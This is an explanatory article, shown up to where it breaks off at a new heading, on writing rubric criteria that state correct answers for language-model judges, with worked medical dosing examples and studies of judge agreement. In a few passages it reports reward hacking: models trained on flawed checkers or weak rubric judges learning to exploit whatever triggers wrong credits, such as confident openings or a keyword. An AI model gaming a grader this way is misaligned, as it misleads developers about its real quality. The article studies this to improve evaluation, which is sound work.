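# Writing rubric criteria that state the correct answer

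## What is a rubric criterion, and who checks it?

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a grader uses to mark one answer. Each criterion is a single statement, such as "recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours", and the grader decides whether the answer meets it. The grader can be a person or a language model, which is called a judge in this role. Developers use rubrics to mark free-form answers in fields such as medicine, law and science, at first mainly to compare models and increasingly to train them. The wording of each criterion therefore matters a good deal, particularly whether it names a subject or states the correct answer.

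Rubrics come from educational assessment, where they turn a marker's unspoken sense of quality into a written standard that other markers can apply. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys their spread to language models and adapts three forms from the classroom. Holistic rubrics give one overall mark, analytic rubrics score each dimension of quality separately, and atomic rubrics make every criterion a yes-or-no proposition. HealthBench, a large medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, uses the yes-or-no form.

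### Why matching a string fails

When a question has one short answer, a program can mark responses by extracting the final answer and comparing it with a reference answer, meaning a correct answer that somebody wrote or approved in advance. The program may reject a correct answer that is written differently from the reference, since "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers, including an audit of 226,000 rejected answers. In that audit, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, and most of these were in an unexpected language, format or notation. Results also depend on a checker's settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference.

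Rule-based checkers miss more correct answers outside mathematics. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a project on training models to reason across many subjects, a rule-based checker agreed with only 22.2% of a sample of 50,000 verdicts in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged an answer correct. Gemini's own mistakes may explain a small share of that gap, but the pattern of disagreement suggests that the checker was mostly at fault. Disagreements were most common when the answer was a list or a piece of text, and they occurred even in multiple choice, when a model wrote out the option instead of giving its letter.

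An examiner can avoid this problem by restricting the form of the answers. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules and scored them by exact match. Only 26 of the 228 answer fields took free text; the others took a yes or no, a number, or a choice from a closed set. On the questions with free-text fields, Epstein estimates that automatically tidying the wording would have made only 20 of 458 wrong answers match. Exact matching can therefore work for questions with a restricted form of answer, such as the minimum interval between two vaccine doses, but it can't be used to mark an explanation of a treatment plan.

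Comparing a treatment plan's wording with that of a sound plan is an unreliable way to grade it, because two sound plans may hardly share a sentence and a dangerous plan may differ from a sound one by a single number. Many developers ask a judge for an overall mark out of ten, but a 6 alone doesn't show what was missing or why the judge took marks off. A rubric replaces that one broad judgement with several narrow ones.

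### One grading, step by step

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a worked example from a dataset of about 20,000 medical questions. The question gives the laboratory values of a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is far too acidic) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 mEq (a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), but he should receive only about 150 mEq at first because rapid correction is risky. A language model wrote the criteria from reference answers like this one.

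Three of the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2. Suppose a model cites the man's weight and all his blood values correctly, says that a base deficit of −40 means severe acidosis and calls for caution, and then recommends giving the whole 780 mEq within four hours.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Correct verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | not met | 0 |
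| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | met | 3 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis needing caution | 2 | met | 2 |

When all weights are positive, the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. With wⱼ for the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

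Here the score is (0 + 3 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.5. An answer with the right dose and the right patient data that doesn't mention the base deficit would get (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores between 0 and 1, so questions with seven and twenty criteria can be averaged together.

A criterion's weight matters only relative to the other weights in the rubric. The complete rubric for this question has six positive criteria with a total weight of 22, plus one negative criterion that penalizes a fault. The dose is worth half the score in the short version, but 5/22, or 23%, of the positive weight in the complete one. An answer that recommended 300 mEq, double the intended dose, but satisfied the other five positive criteria would still earn a decent-looking 17/22, or about 0.77.

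It is less clear how precise the weights need to be. For their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the individual numbers with labels that had fixed values, such as 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important" and 0.3 for "optional". The model trained without these labels scored 38.8% on a sample of HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for the model trained with them. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

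### What the judge does

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that works in the usual way. It sends the judge one criterion at a time, together with the question and the answer. The judge returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a sentence or two citing evidence from the answer. Separate calls cost more than one call for the whole list, but they reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point affects the marks on the rest. The user decides how a "cannot assess" verdict affects the total. If the judge could not assess the base-deficit criterion in the table above, dropping it from the numerator and the denominator would give 3/8, and counting it as zero would give 3/10.

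Some developers don't add up points for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the entire rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, and models trained on that rating did best overall in their tests. The fixed sum is easier to inspect, though, because anyone can see which criterion a response lost points on.

A program can check some criteria without a language model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a rubric format in which each criterion has a tag showing which of the two checks it. The program marks a criterion if it can extract the relevant content and compare it with a known target, such as an option letter or a time of day. A language model judges the criteria that require an understanding of language.

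Rao and Callison-Burch tested how well a model judge applies criteria to students' short answers to four well-defined university chemistry questions. Human graders had already marked the answers on 27 yes-or-no criteria. Without any marked examples, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdict on 639 of 819 decisions, or 78.0%. With five examples, it matched 80.7%. A smaller model that other researchers had trained on this task reached 86.8%.

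Graded scales seem harder to mark exactly than yes-or-no criteria. On a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the same judge matched the reference verdict 87% of the time on the yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, and only 38% to 58% of the time on four scales for qualities such as helpfulness. Its scale ratings were usually within one step of the reference. Rao and Callison-Burch rightly warn against reading this as a general ranking of formats, since the set had only one yes-or-no criterion.

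A judge can deny a point that the answer earned, or mark a criterion as met when the answer doesn't meet it. The second error is called a wrong credit. In the acidosis example, a judge might notice a clear dosing recommendation, overlook that it gives 780 instead of 150, and mark the criterion as met. The score would rise from 0.5 to 1.0, giving a dangerous answer full marks.

Language models appear to be more prone than string checkers to accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But in another study, one reward model (a model trained to output scores) accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

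### Comparing models and training them

The older use of a rubric score is to compare finished systems. Rao and Callison-Burch tested research assistants from OpenAI, Google and xAI on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 expert questions with 931 weighted criteria. Two judge models scored the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Google's system an average of 0.692, OpenAI's 0.620 and xAI's 0.579. Gemini 3 Flash scored all three higher, at 0.810, 0.771 and 0.618, but ranked them in the same order. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts.

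So a comparison can still be reliable despite a fair number of errors, as long as they affect all systems equally. Close results are less reliable. The gap between Google and OpenAI was statistically significant with Claude as judge but not with Gemini, and in the benchmark's own earlier evaluation, which used an older Claude model as judge, OpenAI led by 0.703 to 0.693.

Chen and colleagues date the broad move from using rubrics to mark answers to using them to train models to 2025 and 2026. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned more. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check the result. Using a rubric score as the reward lets developers extend the method to questions that a program can't check. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B,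 with rubric rewards. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini marked them. Training then made answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and those that scored below it less likely. On HealthBench, the best variant did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall rating without a rubric.

The practice has reached large commercial models, though its extent is hard to establish. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but note that these reports only partly document the practice.

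In training, a wrong credit affects what the model learns to write. Suppose four answers to the acidosis question all recommend 780 mEq and all deserve 0.5, but the judge wrongly credits the dose in one of them. The scores are now 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, with an average of 0.625. The wrongly credited answer is 0.375 above the average and the others are 0.125 below, so the algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like that one. If the judge's error was random, the next round will favour some other answer and the effects will mostly cancel out. But if something in the text caused the error, such as a confident opening, the model will produce more confident openings, collect more wrong credits, and be pushed further in the same direction.

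Experiments with simpler checkers support this. Gupta and Joshi describe one study that flipped the reward on 40% of the questions during training; the model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". By the end, the model solved only 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean checker. The overall error rate predicts the damage poorly because the damage depends on whether the model can find and use whatever triggers the checker's errors.

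The same process can happen with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with a weak judge. The training score rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges levelled off.

### Criteria for one question and criteria for all

General criteria apply to every question. Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, uses a fixed set of such principles, including helpfulness and honesty. Question-specific criteria apply to a single question, like the 150 mEq criterion above. Shan and Shao treat the two as ends of one scale. Before anyone has seen the question, the general principles describe what tends to matter, and the question then narrows them down. Rubrics for a whole field, such as medicine, fall in between.

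Generic criteria take little work to write, since one list serves for every question. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with such a list, which had entries like "response is concise" and "response contains correct information", and it did worse than models trained with question-specific rubrics. They attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires and the mistakes that answers to it commonly contain.

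For some tasks it makes sense to use both a question-specific rubric and a general quality rubric. *R2-Write* (2026) studies creative writing and reports, where no single correct text exists, and scores each piece on both. Three human experts reviewed the judges' scores and reasoning on 100 cases and agreed with 90.3% of them on average. That figure probably overstates the judges' reliability, because the experts saw each verdict and the reasoning for it before forming their own view.

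For questions of fact, a general criterion is weaker because it doesn't give the judge the answer. A judge deciding whether the acidosis answer "contains correct information" must already know the right dose or work it out, whereas the author of a question-specific criterion can write the dose down.

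## What does it mean for a criterion to state the correct answer?

A criterion can be written for one particular question without giving the judge the answer. A response meets a topic-mention criterion by raising a subject, whatever it says about that subject. A specific-assertion criterion states the value, fact or conclusion that the response must contain.

Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the right dose is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. One reply recommends 10 mg/kg. Another recommends 100 mg/kg, ten times too much. A third explains that children's doses depend on weight and age and advises the parent to measure carefully, but never gives a figure. All three replies meet the criterion "discusses dosing", but only the first meets "recommends 10 mg/kg". A rubric with only the "discusses dosing" criterion would give all three the same mark.

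A judge may not read "discusses dosing" so literally. If it recognizes 100 mg/kg as dangerous, it may withhold the point, while another judge grants it. Both verdicts are defensible because the criterion doesn't specify what the reply must contain.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), a project on training a model to write research reports from web searches, calls a criterion "assertive" if it states concretely what the response should contain and "descriptive" if it doesn't. For example, "mentions benchmarks A and B" is assertive, while "discusses benchmarks" is descriptive. The paper notes that descriptive criteria are easier to write because they require no factual knowledge, but a model can score well on them by covering a point superficially or even making facts up.

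Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, a method for designing questions and rubrics together, instead classify criteria by what the judge has to know. They call a criterion "constitutive" if a judge can mark it using only its text and the response, and "presupposing" if the judge must supply the standard of correctness. "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" is constitutive. "Provides a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when freezing" is presupposing, because the judge has to decide what counts as accurate.

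### From a topic to a value

Most criteria fall somewhere between a bare topic and a full answer. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of rubrics as training rewards, includes a criterion that states the full answer. The question is how much Ringer's lactate (a salt solution given through a vein) a one-year-old child weighing 6 kg with acute gastroenteritis should receive over six hours, and how fast. The criterion requires 180 mL/hour for the first hour and 84 mL/hour for the next five. The table starts with three weaker versions, written here for comparison, and ends with the published one.

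| What the criterion does | Criterion | A wrong reply that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Names a topic | Discusses fluid replacement | Says that fluids matter and gives no amount |
| Lists items to cover | Gives a volume and a rate | 6,000 mL at 1,000 mL/hour |
| Asserts a fact | Says that the first hour needs a faster rate than the rest | 500 mL/hour, then 100 mL/hour |
| Asserts values with units and conditions | 180 mL/hour for the first hour, then 84 mL/hour for five hours | None with different rates |

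The units and conditions matter as much as the numbers. The published rates add up to 600 mL. If the criterion required 180 mL/hour without limiting it to the first hour, a reply that recommended that rate for all six hours would pass, even though the child would receive 1,080 mL.

Criteria that list items are harder to classify. "Gives a volume and a rate" only names what the reply should provide, whereas "mentions benchmarks A and B" may state the answer itself, depending on the question. The names are the answer if a user asks which benchmarks exist for some task, but only the topic if the user asks how A and B differ. Shao and colleagues don't treat such cases quite consistently. Their definition counts "mention benchmarks A and B" as assertive, but the prompt they gave a language model for sorting criteria lists "mention information about A" among those that make no factual claim.

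### Criteria that only look as if they state the answer

The criterion "States the correct dose" leaves the judge to supply the dose, even though it seems specific because it concerns one number and has a right verdict. If the correct dose is 10 mg/kg and the judge mistakenly uses 100 mg/kg, it will credit the overdose and reject the right answer.

A simple test is to delete the word "correct" and check whether the criterion still gives the answer. "States the correct dose" becomes "states the dose", which is a topic-mention criterion. The published fluid criterion also contains "correct", but it passes because it lists the rates. Criteria that use "accurately" or "appropriate" can fail in the same way. Another criterion in *Chasing the Tail* is that the response "accurately distinguishes" primary from secondary hyperparathyroidism (two forms of a gland disorder that affects calcium) if it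 mentions them. The criterion doesn't state the difference, so a judge without that knowledge can't apply it.

Some criteria contain the answer but don't make clear whether it is required. One of the published examples, about a child with eye cancer, requires the response to specify when to fit an artificial eye after surgery, "(e.g., 4-6 weeks post-surgery)". A judge could pass a reply that says twelve weeks because it specifies a time, or fail it because the judge reads the bracket as the required answer. If four to six weeks is the requirement, the author should remove the "e.g."

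Other criteria, such as "Lists exactly three examples", are easy to check but don't measure whether the content is correct. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) includes a sample grading in which the user wants exactly three bullet points explaining photosynthesis. The response has three by a mechanical count, so it gets the point. It would also get the point if its bullet points claimed that plants turn oxygen into sunlight. The criterion is still worth having because the user asked for three bullet points, but the rubric needs other criteria to check the explanation of photosynthesis.

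### Two sets of writing rules

In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 writes the rubrics, and its prompt contains eleven tips. Six concern the rubric as a whole. The criteria should together cover everything in a perfect response, including the supporting reasoning, and they shouldn't overlap or all be of one type. A model should fail about half of them, and the number of criteria isn't fixed. The other five tips concern single criteria. Each should test one thing, be objectively true or false, contain all the information needed for marking, require no external search, and be phrased so that "yes" means the response is good.

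Two of these tips deal directly with stated answers. The prompt gives "mentions the capital city of Canada" as a faulty criterion and "mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as the corrected one. It also corrects "names any of the Nobel Prize winners in Physics in 2023" to a version that lists Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz and Anne L'Huillier.

Stating the answer helps for slightly different reasons in the two examples. Practically any judge can identify Ottawa as the capital, so stating it mainly removes doubt about whether a reply that says "Toronto" has mentioned the capital. In the Nobel Prize example, the judge may not have the answer. A model whose training data ended before the announcement in October 2023 would have to guess or search.

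The tip on specificity is less helpful. It rightly rejects "the response must be accurate" as vague, but its good example, which requires a list of exactly three examples, is specific only about form. Similarly, the prompt's sample output gives the top weight of 3 to "Does the response provide a list of songs?", which any list of songs would satisfy. A language model that followed the sample more closely than the tips could easily write criteria that only check whether a topic is mentioned.

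Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, give similar rules to people. *PRBench* is a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in finance and law, for which 182 professionals wrote the questions and the rubrics. They had five rules:

- A criterion must be correct, precise and free of misconceptions, which the benchmark calls "constructive".
- The criteria must not repeat one another, and together they must cover a perfect response.
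- Each criterion must test one aspect only.
- It must be objective, meaning that most readers would agree on whether a given response meets it.
- It must include all the information needed to score a response.

An automated check looked for breaches of the rules. Independent experts later reviewed the finished criteria and agreed on the validity of 93.9% of them. This result supports the rubrics as a whole but doesn't show how much each rule contributed.

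The close match between the two sets of rules isn't independent confirmation either, because both papers come mainly from the company Scale AI and share several authors. *DR Tulu* and *QUBRIC* are stronger evidence because they come from elsewhere and also prefer criteria with the content written in.

How much a criterion must contain depends on what else the judge receives. In *Chasing the Tail*, the judge receives the question, the response and the rubric, but no reference answer, so it has the correct answer only if the criterion states it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, each criterion has a separate field for its reference, so the description can be as plain as "conveys the same meaning as the reference". This gives the judge the same information, provided that it receives the reference along with the criterion.

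### The bicarbonate rubric, line by line

In the *Rubrics as Rewards* rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question, most criteria state the correct answer. In the reference answer, the full correction is the base deficit times the patient's weight times 0.3, or 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. The middle column of the table gives shortened versions of the six positive criteria, and the right-hand column gives a version of each that only mentions the topic.

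| Weight | Published criterion | As a topic mention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Applies the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Discusses how to calculate the requirement |
| 5 | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Gives a dosing recommendation |
| 4 | Explains that the first correction is only partial, to avoid complications from correcting too fast | Discusses full and partial correction |
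| 3 | Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780 mEq before adjusting the dose for safety | Shows the steps of the calculation |
| 3 | Uses the weight of 65 kg and the blood values accurately | Refers to the patient's data |
| 2 | Says that a base deficit of −40 mEq/L means severe acidosis needing caution | Comments on the base deficit |

Suppose a reply copies the patient's data accurately and gets everything else wrong. It calls the base deficit mild, multiplies by 3 instead of 0.3, arrives at 7,800 mEq, and recommends giving all of it within four hours because a partial correction would be too slow. This reply scores 22/22 on the topic mentions. It scores 3/22, or about 0.14, on the published criteria, because it meets only the one about patient data. Both figures leave out the rubric's one negative criterion. A perfect reply would score 22/22 on either list, so under the topic mentions it gets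 the same score as a reply that could kill the patient.

A criterion doesn't always have to contain the answer. The criterion about patient data gives the weight but not the blood values, which the judge can find in the question.

Gunjal and colleagues require each criterion to be "self-contained", so that a person or a model can mark it without outside context or knowledge of the field. No criterion meets that standard completely. If a criterion gives a dose of sodium bicarbonate in mEq and a reply recommends 150 mmol, the judge has to know that 1 mmol of it equals 1 mEq. But recognizing the stated answer in another unit takes much less knowledge than working out the dose.

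Their chemistry example is more mixed. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and also asks about "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers). One criterion states that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. Another only requires an explanation, with an example, of how immulcifiers could change solubility, so the judge must decide whether the explanation is good. This is probably because the reference answer is a single sentence that gives only the ethanol result, so the language model that wrote the rubric had no approved answer to draw on for the other parts.

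### Specific, self-contained and objective

Authors often use "specific", "self-contained" and "objective" interchangeably, though they mean different things. The "specificity" tip in *Chasing the Tail*, for instance, mostly requires objectivity. A criterion is specific if only a narrow range of replies can meet it, self-contained if the judge needs no further facts to mark it, and objective if most competent readers would reach the same verdict on a given reply.

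| Criterion | Specific | Self-contained | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions any treatment | no | yes | yes |
| Names a winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics | yes | no | yes |
| Has a friendly tone | no | yes | no |
| Lists exactly three examples | yes | yes | yes |
| Says that the capital of Canada is Toronto | yes | yes | yes |

The Toronto criterion has all three properties but is false. The *PRBench* rule that a criterion must be correct therefore has to be a separate requirement, because a judge who follows a false criterion will mark right answers as wrong.

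The distinction also helps with repairs. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) sorts faulty rubrics into types, two of which are easy to confuse. It calls a rubric "ungrounded" if a definite answer exists but the rubric omits it or the tolerance around it. A rubric has a different fault if it depends on subjective words such as "clear" without indicating what they mean. The author can fix an ungrounded criterion by looking up the answer and writing it in. To fix a subjective one, the author has to decide what the word will mean, because there is no answer to look up.

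### Conclusions, tone and unsettled questions

A criterion can state a conclusion as well as a number. One question in *Chasing the Tail* concerns a patient with a head injury who is producing a lot of urine and has too much sodium in his blood. The criterion states that his urine concentration of 316 mOsm/kg is inappropriately low for that sodium level. The author has already done the medical reasoning, so the judge only has to check whether the reply states this conclusion.

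A model can reach the right conclusion by luck, though, so a rubric meant to test reasoning has to state the steps as well. The bicarbonate rubric does this by giving separate points for the formula, the calculation and the reason for a smaller dose. *QUBRIC* gives the example of a trading model that is 95% accurate on historical data but loses money in live trading. The criterion requires the response to identify look-ahead bias, or data leakage, and to explain that processing all the data before splitting it lets future information into the training set. This would be better as two criteria, but it gives the judge both the diagnosis and the reason for it.

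A criterion can state the reasoning this fully without returning to string matching. *QUBRIC* instructs its judge to mark concepts instead of exact terms, so "smaller objects have proportionally more surface" satisfies a criterion about the surface-area-to-volume ratio. The reply must state the concept or directly imply it, and the judge must not fill in gaps.

Tone has no correct answer in this sense, and Shao and colleagues class criteria about style and tone as making no factual claim. A rubric writer can still tie the judgement to things a judge can observe. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* recommends checklists, thresholds, examples and decision rules, such as counting an explanation as clear if it defines the term and gives one example. Its example rubric for a professional email declining a meeting checks that the email has a greeting and a sign-off,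 proposes another time, and contains no insulting language. Judges should agree on these more often than on "is polite", but a cold, grudging email can meet them all. When tone is important, it may be better to accept some disagreement between judges and keep a criterion about the overall impression.

Questions without a settled answer are the hardest, because a specific assertion can impose an answer that the evidence doesn't support. Other questions are too broad. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang and colleagues give the example "explain machine learning", for which no rubric could list everything a good reply might contain, leaving only vague criteria. They rewrite such questions until one or two key points form the only valid core answer. One user had asked what testosterone level is safe in men. The rewritten question describes an Olympic powerlifter with a level of 1,450 ng/dL, and the criteria require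 the response to include ruling out natural causes and checking for outside sources of the hormone. This makes grading easier, but it also changes what the rubric tests, since the user had asked about men in general. *PRBench* makes a smaller change for a similar reason. It encourages its experts to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, because a legal question may have a definite answer in one country and none in general.

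*OpenRubrics* (2025), a project on generating rubrics automatically, bans specific facts from its criteria. The rubric writer may note that the better of two responses correctly called Zeus a myth, but only as a temporary observation. The final criterion must be a universal principle, and it is invalid if it mentions particular names, numbers or historical facts. This rule makes sense for open-ended requests, because a criterion copied from one good response can penalize another that is just as good. For a factual question it seems a mistake, because it removes the information that a poorly informed judge needs.

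Even when experts disagree, a criterion can often state a definite fact about the disagreement. If trials of a treatment conflict, a judge applying "says whether the treatment works" has to take a side. "Says that the two largest trials reached opposite results" is a better criterion because the judge can check for that fact, and a reply that confidently picks one side without mentioning the conflict would fail.

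## Do graders judge more accurately when the answer is written down?

A judge that doesn't have the answer must work it out before grading, so gaps in its knowledge cause grading errors. Writing the answer into the criterion removes that step.

A judge and the model that wrote the reply may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training text, so they probably make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. An unsure judge may also accept a reply because it sounds confident. Stating the correct answer should therefore help most on questions the judge can't solve, and hardly at all on easy ones, such as what the capital of Canada is.

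### An exam graded with and without the key

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extracted each question and its marking scheme from the published exam papers. The main study used 24 of these questions. In a follow-up, Lin tested what the scheme itself contributes, using the twelve questions with the most detailed schemes, in subjects such as geography, chemistry and mathematics. The same judges graded the same answers with the full scheme, with the official answer but no criteria, and with neither.

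The six judges were only two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it responds). The same six configurations had written the answers. Lin added two more answer sheets to check the scale, one with the official answers and one left blank.

Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

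ICC = answer variance / (answer variance + judge variance + residual variance)

Judge variance is high when some judges are consistently more generous than others. Residual variance is high when judges disagree about particular answers. An ICC of 1 means any judge could replace any other, and an ICC of 0 means the scores don't reflect differences between the answers at all.

An ICC can fall because the judges disagree more or because the answers' scores are closer together. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the answers differ with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the judges' disagreements have a standard deviation of 0.08. The ICC is 0.24² / (0.24² + 0.08²) = 0.90. If the judges disagree by the same amount but the answers differ with a standard deviation of only 0.08, the ICC drops to 0.50. Lin found a case like this in a separate group of six questions without published criteria. The judges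 disagreed no more than on questions with detailed schemes, but they gave every answer nearly the same mark, so the ICC was only 0.466.

The table below gives the results for the twelve questions. The last column shows how far apart the judges placed the six writers, relative to the full scheme, on the five questions where the writers' scores had clearly differed.

| What the judge received | ICC | Rise in average score | Median spread between writers |
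|---|---|---|---|
| Full marking scheme, including the official answer | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria while keeping the official answer made almost no difference. Removing the answer as well made the judges less consistent and more generous. They then gave the sheet of official answers an average of 0.957, though it should have earned full marks.

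The results for individual questions fit the explanation that judges without a key have to solve the problem themselves. The mathematics question kept 108% of its spread and one civics question kept 102%, and Lin describes both as questions a judge can work out for itself. Questions whose answers a judge could only check against the key kept between 30% and 36%. The median of the five was 68%, so the remaining question must have kept 68%.

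Reasoning effort showed a similar pattern. In the main study, judges graded all 24 questions with whatever guidance the examiners had published, and raising a judge's effort changed its average score by at most 0.006. Without the official answer, grading "turns back into answering", as Lin puts it, and effort began to matter. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores differed from the consensus under the full scheme by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

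More capable judges didn't improve the grading either when they had the full scheme. Lin had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the stronger models from the same two companies, grade all 24 questions, and their scores were as close to the consensus as the cheaper judges' scores. The most expensive pair of judges had a lower ICC than the cheapest pair (0.813 against 0.913). For developers who grade many answers to the same questions, this suggests spending money on getting the answer right once and then using a cheaper judge. How much cheaper is unclear, because Luna and Sonnet 5 are small only compared with other models in their families.

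No human marked the answers in this experiment, so the scores could be checked for accuracy only on the two constructed sheets. The sample was only twelve questions, and the result on spread rests on five of them. Each judge graded each answer only once per condition. Three of the twelve questions, all writing tasks, had no official answer, so there was no answer key to keep for them in the second condition.

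Lin also tested a separate answer key, so the experiment didn't compare criteria worded like "states the correct dose" with ones worded like "recommends 10 mg/kg". It supports showing the judge the answer, which a criterion can do. The finding that criteria add little beyond the answer may also apply only to exams. The official answer to a short question contains nearly everything the criteria ask for, but a reference treatment plan is only one of many acceptable plans, so the judge needs criteria to tell which parts are essential.

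### Judges can agree and still be wrong

An ICC measures how much judges agree, not how accurate they are. If three judges think the correct dose is 100 mg/kg when it is 10 mg/kg, and all credit the overdose, they agree perfectly but are wrong. Lin's judges may well have become more accurate when they had the official answer, but the ICC alone can't show that.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, show that judges can agree with one another without agreeing with humans. They tried to improve rubrics without using any human verdicts. Five judges first marked a sample of items, and the procedure selected the criteria on which they disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those criteria for clarity, adding examples of items that the judges had unanimously passed or failed. As a control, the same model edited an equal number of randomly chosen other criteria in the same way.

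The clearest result came from SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had rated for qualities such as coherence and relevance. Han and Kim measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Clarifying the disputed criteria raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, and the control edits had almost no effect. The study detected no clear change in the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by how similarly they ranked the summaries. It went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change of −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

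This is probably because the rewriting model had no information about what the experts meant. For example, some judges might take "relevant" to mean that a summary covers the main points, while others take it to mean that the summary contains nothing superfluous. Rewriting the criterion to specify one meaning makes the judges agree, but if the experts meant the other, the judges will consistently apply the wrong standard. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human verdicts or the original instructions to decide what the criteria should mean.

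The study also used medical conversations from HealthBench and a set of chatbot dialogues. Neither showed a gain in agreement that met the thresholds set in advance. The HealthBench result isn't surprising, since the procedure edited only 5 of 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the items.

These results don't contradict Lin's, because the rewriting supplied no correct answers. Questions about a summary's quality often have no correct answer. But the results do weaken any argument that treats agreement between judges as proof of a good rubric. Judges could also agree closely when a criterion states a false answer.

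### Comparing judges with people

Experiments that compare a judge's verdicts with human ones are more useful here. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on long reports written by AI research assistants from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The benchmark has 101 research requests with 2,593 criteria, all written by people, and nine annotators marked 303 reports against the criteria.

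Sharma and colleagues tested whether putting short examples inside a criterion helps. A criterion that asks for a relevant policy, for instance, might name two policies in brackets after "e.g.". They measured the match between judge and annotators with macro F1, which is 1 when every verdict matches. For each type of verdict, F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that type that were right with the share of the annotators' verdicts of that type that the judge found. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores over the types, so a judge can't score well by always giving the most common verdict.

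| Verdicts allowed | Report from | Without examples | With examples | Expanded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met or not met | Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Met or not met | Google | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| Met or not met | OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
| Met, partly met or not met | Perplexity | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| Met, partly met or not met | Google | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
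| Met, partly met or not met | OpenAI | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

Adding examples improved the match in all six comparisons, raising F1 by 0.012 to 0.036. This modestly supports stating the correct answer in the criterion, because an example after "e.g." leaves open whether other answers would also count.

In the last column, where a language model expanded the criteria with qualifiers and examples of its own, the match fell by 15 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to changes in meaning and emphasis. The annotators may have marked the reports against the original wording, in which case a judge that faithfully applied the expanded wording was marking a different requirement. Han and Kim also had a model rewrite whole rubrics once, but forbade it to add new requirements, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on each dataset. Longer criteria don't seem to help unless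 the added text contains correct information that the judge needs.

### When the judge doesn't know the culture

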